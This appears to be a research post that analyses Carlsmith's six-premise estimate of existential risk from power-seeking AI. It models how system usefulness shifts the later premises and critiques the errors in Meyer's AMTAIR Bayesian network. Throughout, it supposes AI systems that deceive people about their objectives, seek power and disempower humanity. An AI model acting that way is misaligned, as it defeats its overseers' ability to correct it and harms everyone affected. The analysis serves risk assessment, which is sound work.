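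Martin and colleagues also let users combine Carlsmith's argument with broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true. These considerations don't depend on whether planning systems are useful, so giving them weight makes the estimate less sensitive to the incentive premise. In a weighted average that gives Carlsmith's argument three-quarters of the weight, lowering the premise's probability from 80% to 20% reduces the estimate by 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.9.

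## How high and low usefulness change the later steps together

How useful a planning system is probably affects how many copies developers sell, how much authority they give it and how many flaws they tolerate, so a change in usefulness should usually change several premises at once. Anyone who changes only the incentive premise is assuming that developers would treat a slightly useful system just like an extremely useful one in all these ways.

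Carlsmith's figures contain one such link. He assigns a 40% probability to the third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, if incentives are strong, and 35% in his shorter argument, which doesn't assume strong incentives. If incentives have an 80% chance of being strong, the two figures are consistent when the premise has a probability of about 15% under weak incentives, because 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. Carlsmith rounded these numbers, so the 15% is very rough.

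Carlsmith's original multiplication is valid because he estimated each premise's probability assuming that the earlier premises are true. The result becomes unreliable if someone revises the second premise but keeps his later figures, which he chose with a different level of usefulness in mind.

### What else depends on usefulness

In the high-usefulness scenario, APS systems run research projects and businesses far better than anything else can. In the low-usefulness scenario, they are barely better than simpler tools, and developers build them mainly because they are cheap or because planning appears as a by-product.

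High usefulness attracts investment, which pays for more chips and researchers, so APS systems probably arrive sooner. This raises the probability of the first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and gives safety researchers less time. In the low scenario, APS systems might not arrive until after 2070. Carlsmith's estimate would then fall, because it only covers risk up to that year, but some of the risk would only be delayed.

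Usefulness also affects which flaws developers accept. A developer that expects to earn more from a system will accept a higher risk of disaster to deploy it, which makes the third and fourth premises more likely. But a successful company also has more to lose, so a firm that earns $50 billion a year from its agents might delay a new version it has doubts about if a scandal could drive customers away from the old one.

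The number of copies matters because the fourth premise requires about $1 trillion of damage. If a misaligned system typically did $10 million of damage before someone stopped it, reaching that total would take 100,000 failures. A product with a few hundred customers couldn't cause that many, but one with millions of users could, especially since copies of the same system are likely to share the same flaw. Authority can matter even more, because a single copy that controls a national payment system could do more harm than thousands that draft reports. People are also more likely to give that kind of control to a system that has been very useful.

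The effect on correction is harder to predict. High usefulness would bring money for monitoring, and researchers could use good AI systems to look for flaws in others. Wide use might also expose problems while the systems are still too weak to do much harm. But people find it hard to switch off something they depend on. A hospital that has dismissed its scheduling staff can't easily stop using the system that replaced them. In the low scenario, the hospital could go back to its old software within days, but safety researchers would have less money and less capable tools.

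Low usefulness can also be dangerous, because if planning appears only as a by-product, a developer may not realise that its system plans and so may never test it for power-seeking. The third and fourth premises could then be more likely than we would expect from the system's modest usefulness.

### A worked example

The table gives each scenario some illustrative numbers. It keeps Carlsmith's values for the first, fifth and sixth premises.

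| Premise | Carlsmith | High usefulness | Low usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives are strong | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| 4. High-impact failures occur | 65% | 70% | 50% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Risk | 5.1% | 7.0% | 1.5% |

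If only the second premise changed, the risk would be 5.8% with high usefulness and 2.6% with low usefulness, a ratio of 2.25. When the third and fourth premises also change, each by no more than 20 percentage points, the ratio rises to 4.7.

The effects that lower risk can offset much of this increase. Suppose high usefulness also brings in money for better monitoring and faster responses, which reduces the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 30%. The risk in the high scenario then falls from 7.0% to 5.3%. If the extra money also makes alignment easier and lowers the probability of the third premise from 45% to 35%, the risk falls to 4.1%, which is below Carlsmith's original 5.1% despite the stronger incentives.

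Lowering the high scenario's risk to 1.5% through correction alone would be much harder, because the probability of the fifth premise would have to fall to about 8.5%. Earlier arrival would instead raise that risk. If feasibility is 80% in the high scenario and 50% in the low one, and neither safety nor correction improves, the risks are 8.6% and 1.1%.

Someone who doesn't know which scenario is right can average them. With an 80% chance of high usefulness and a 20% chance of low, the average probability of strong incentives is 80%, which is Carlsmith's figure, and the average risk is 5.9%. Averaging each premise's probability separately and then multiplying gives 5.5%, so ignoring the links between the premises hardly changes the overall estimate.

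The links between usefulness and the later steps matter much more when new evidence arrives. If this person learned that usefulness was low, their estimate should fall from 5.9% to 1.5%. Someone who started from Carlsmith's figures and changed only the incentive premise would go from 5.1% to 2.6%, a fall a little over half as large. Research into comparative usefulness is therefore more valuable than the one-premise calculation implies, provided that usefulness affects the later steps as assumed here.

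### A network that language models built

A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, can represent many links at once. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every state of its causes. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, Meyer (2025) used language models to turn Carlsmith's report into a network of 23 variables.

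In Meyer's software, AMTAIR, a language model first lists the report's main claims and which of them influence which others. The software then turns this list into questions about probabilities, over 100 for Carlsmith's report, and a language model answers them. According to *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter on the software, the model used Carlsmith's own estimates where he gave any and inferred reasonable values elsewhere.

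In the model, APS systems have an 85% chance of being highly useful. Usefulness directly affects only one other variable, incentives, which also depend on competition between developers. If usefulness is high, the probability of strong incentives is 95% with strong competition and 80% with weak competition. If usefulness is low, the probabilities are 70% and 30%, respectively.

Incentives then affect whether developers deploy potentially misaligned systems. With strong incentives, the probability of deployment is 90% if the AI deceives people about its objectives and 75% if it doesn't. With weak incentives, it is 60% with deception and 30% without. Deception makes deployment more likely because people who don't know a system's real objectives have less reason to hold it back.

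The thesis doesn't report how much usefulness matters in the end, but its tables contain enough information to calculate it:

| Probability of | If usefulness is high | If usefulness is low |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 91% | 60% |
| Deployment | 79% | 68% |
| Misaligned power-seeking | 29% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe | 11.3% | 9.8% |

A difference of 31 percentage points in incentives shrinks to less than one and a half points in the risk of catastrophe. Each step weakens the effect. Averaged over whether the AI deceives people, deployment is 82.5% likely with strong incentives and 45% likely with weak ones. Since that gap is only 37.5 points, a 31-point change in incentives changes deployment by just 12 points. Deployment then matters only if APS systems exist, which the tables make 51% likely, and even deployed systems don't always seek power. Multiplying the effects of all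 the steps gives

0.3125 × 0.375 × 0.309 × 0.412 × 0.95 ≈ 0.014.

Raising the incentive premise from 60% to 91% would increase the risk by about half in Carlsmith's multiplication, but the risk increases by only 14% in the network. The main reason is that the multiplication counts no risk when incentives are weak, whereas in the network developers still deploy potentially misaligned systems 45% of the time in that case. It is sensible to allow for some deployment when incentives are weak, but 45% is high for systems that nobody has much reason to use, so the network probably understates the effect of usefulness.

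It also leaves out most of the effects in the two scenarios, with no arrow from usefulness to the arrival of APS systems, the scale of their power-seeking or people's ability to correct problems. Adding one more arrow could reverse the result. The tables give effective correction a 54% chance. If that rose to 70% when usefulness was high, the risk of catastrophe would be 9.7%, slightly lower than with low usefulness. If it fell to 40% because people had come to depend on the systems, the risk would be 12.6%.

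The network also has no variable for how useful APS systems are compared with simpler systems. Its existing usefulness variable is whether APS systems are "very useful for many valuable tasks", which could be true even if simpler systems did those tasks equally well.

### Why the network's numbers don't fit together

The network gives each variable an overall probability and a table of probabilities for each state of its causes. These should agree but often don't. For example, the network gives a 0.208 overall probability that humanity permanently loses power. Its table for existential catastrophe gives a probability of 0.95 if that happens and zero otherwise. The overall probability of catastrophe should therefore be 0.208 × 0.95, or about 0.20, but the network gives 0.05.

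The 0.05 is Carlsmith's final estimate, and 0.208 is the product of his first three premises. The language model may have stopped multiplying too early, since his first five premises give 0.054, which would have fitted. This isn't the only mismatch:

| Variable | Stated probability | Probability implied by the tables |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems exist | 65% | 51% |
| Incentives are strong | 80% | 87% |
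| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 68% |
| Developers deploy | 70% | 77% |
| Misaligned power-seeking occurs | 34% | 28% |
| Correction is effective | 60% | 54% |
| Humanity loses power permanently | 21% | 12% |
| Existential catastrophe | 5% | 11% |

The largest gap is in the difficulty of alignment. The network's stated figure is Carlsmith's 40%, but its three causes of difficulty are all likely, and the table makes alignment hard in most cases where they occur. The tables therefore reflect a considerably more pessimistic view than Carlsmith's in 2021.

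A simple check would have caught these errors. Even the thesis's small test example, about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, has two overall probabilities swapped. There is also a programming error. The software infers the arrows from each line's indentation, and the line for humanity's loss of power, the catastrophe variable, isn't indented. That variable therefore has no causes, and its probability stays at 5% whatever a user changes elsewhere in the network.

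These faults also affect Meyer's policy example, in which governments require safety certificates. In the example, the requirement cuts the probability of deployment from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and risk falls from about 5% to 1.2%. Setting deployment to those levels in the tables reduces the risk from 11% to between 3% and 4%. This fall is proportionally smaller, but still far larger than the difference between high and low usefulness. In this network, a rule that prevents deployment therefore reduces risk much more than discovering that APS systems aren't very useful. This conclusion is only as reliable as the figure it depends on, a 45% chance of deployment under weak incentives.

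Meyer acknowledges that the method has yet to be carefully tested. When two people built networks by hand from another paper on AI risk, they largely agreed about which claims influence which, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, which is about the size of the entire effect of usefulness on incentives.

In *Discussion*, a later chapter, Meyer replies to the objection that exact probabilities give false confidence. Meyer argues that the 5% holds only on the assumptions of Carlsmith's model, and that users can replace single numbers with ranges or find out which numbers affect the result. This is a good defence of networks in general, but it doesn't justify the 5%, which doesn't follow from this network's own tables.

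Meyer also accepts that a network can go wrong when a hidden common cause affects several variables, and suggests adding that cause explicitly. For example, a variable for research culture could influence both AI capabilities and investment in safety. Usefulness could also be a common cause if it had arrows to timing, deployment and correction, but someone would have to estimate a probability for each affected variable under every combination of its causes. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with five needs 32.

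### Whether six premises make the risk look too small

Nate Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland, who both reviewed Carlsmith's report, object to how it divides up the problem. Soares argues that the six premises make catastrophe look unlikely, because it happens only if six things all go wrong. One could instead treat catastrophe as the default and list what has to go right to prevent it. He also thinks people avoid giving any single premise a very high probability because it feels overconfident. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get a total risk above about 26% from six premises, however dangerous they think AI is.

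The same habit would distort a list of requirements for survival in the opposite direction. If six things have to go right and nobody will put any of them above 80%, the estimated chance of survival can't exceed about 26%, so the estimated risk is at least about 74%. Working through both lists therefore helps, because if they give very different answers, at least one set of probabilities is wrong.

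Multiplying the premises' probabilities also understates the risk if people forget that the premises share causes. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Each premise on its own has a 60% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. But the chance that all six are true is 53% if alignment is hard and almost zero if it is easy, so the risk is the average of the two, about 27%.

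Carlsmith's method avoids this error if people follow it properly. Once the first five premises in this example have come true, alignment is almost certainly hard, so the sixth should get a probability of nearly 90%. This is psychologically difficult because people have to imagine that five alarming things have already happened before they estimate the sixth. For usefulness, the error was only the difference between 5.5% and 5.9%, because the two scenarios were much less extreme.

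Lifland objects to what readers picture when they estimate the premises, and wants them to ask how we could reach a "win condition". In strategy board games, this is a position from which a player is very likely to win. For AI, it would be a position where dangerous APS systems are very unlikely to appear. For example, the main developers might agree to slow down, use AI systems that lack some APS properties to watch for dangerous ones, and spend the extra time on alignment research.

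He thinks Carlsmith's framing leads readers to ask whether a particular system would disempower humanity. Safety requires that no developer anywhere ever deploys such a system. High usefulness makes safety harder to maintain, since more developers will be tempted to break any agreement that protects it.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a very good future would be too broad a task, because people could miss that future by misusing aligned AI or through a disaster unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether we can reach a state where nobody deploys APS systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could say more about this. Lifland accepted that unrelated disasters were outside the report's scope, but still thought that anyone estimating the risk of an obvious catastrophe needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent one.

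Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, so the premises don't always produce a low estimate. He put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%, so he thought the premises left out some of the risk. That difference of 5–10 percentage points is much smaller than the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

### When the order of events matters

Froolow, the health economist behind the survey of people interested in AI risk, has a different objection to the structure, which is that Carlsmith's premises leave out the possibility that someone solves alignment after APS systems arrive but before they cause a catastrophe. Froolow therefore built a second model in which an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic could come first and prevent the others.

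In Froolow's simulation, the AI still has to pass steps like Carlsmith's, but each step takes time. The simulation draws these times at random from a 2022 survey and runs thousands of times. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only these medians would always have the solution arriving a few years after the catastrophe. But about a fifth of the responses had alignment solved first. Including the full range of dates reduced the risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, although a higher risk of other disasters offset part of this reduction.

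In this model, inventing advanced AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk. Each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though Froolow doubts that the model is good enough to support such an exact figure. If low usefulness delayed APS systems by 20 years, the delay alone would raise that chance by about two percentage points.

The model treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely. Froolow admits that money or expertise might limit progress more than time does, and usefulness affects how much money there is. Delay would also help less if researchers can't solve alignment until they have advanced systems to study.

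A simpler race shows what is at stake. Let c be the chance of an AI catastrophe each year and a the chance that someone solves alignment, and suppose that both stay constant and can't happen in the same year. The probability that the catastrophe comes first is

c / (c + a).

With c at 1% and a at 9%, the risk is 10%. If high usefulness doubles both, everything happens sooner, but the risk stays at 10%. If it doubles c and raises a only to 12%, the risk rises to 14%. If it doubles c and triples a, the risk falls to 7%. Higher usefulness therefore makes this race more dangerous only if it speeds up catastrophe more than it speeds up alignment research. Without outside pressure, that seems the more likely result, because developers can sell better capabilities directly but profit from alignment research only when it solves a problem that customers or regulators have noticed.
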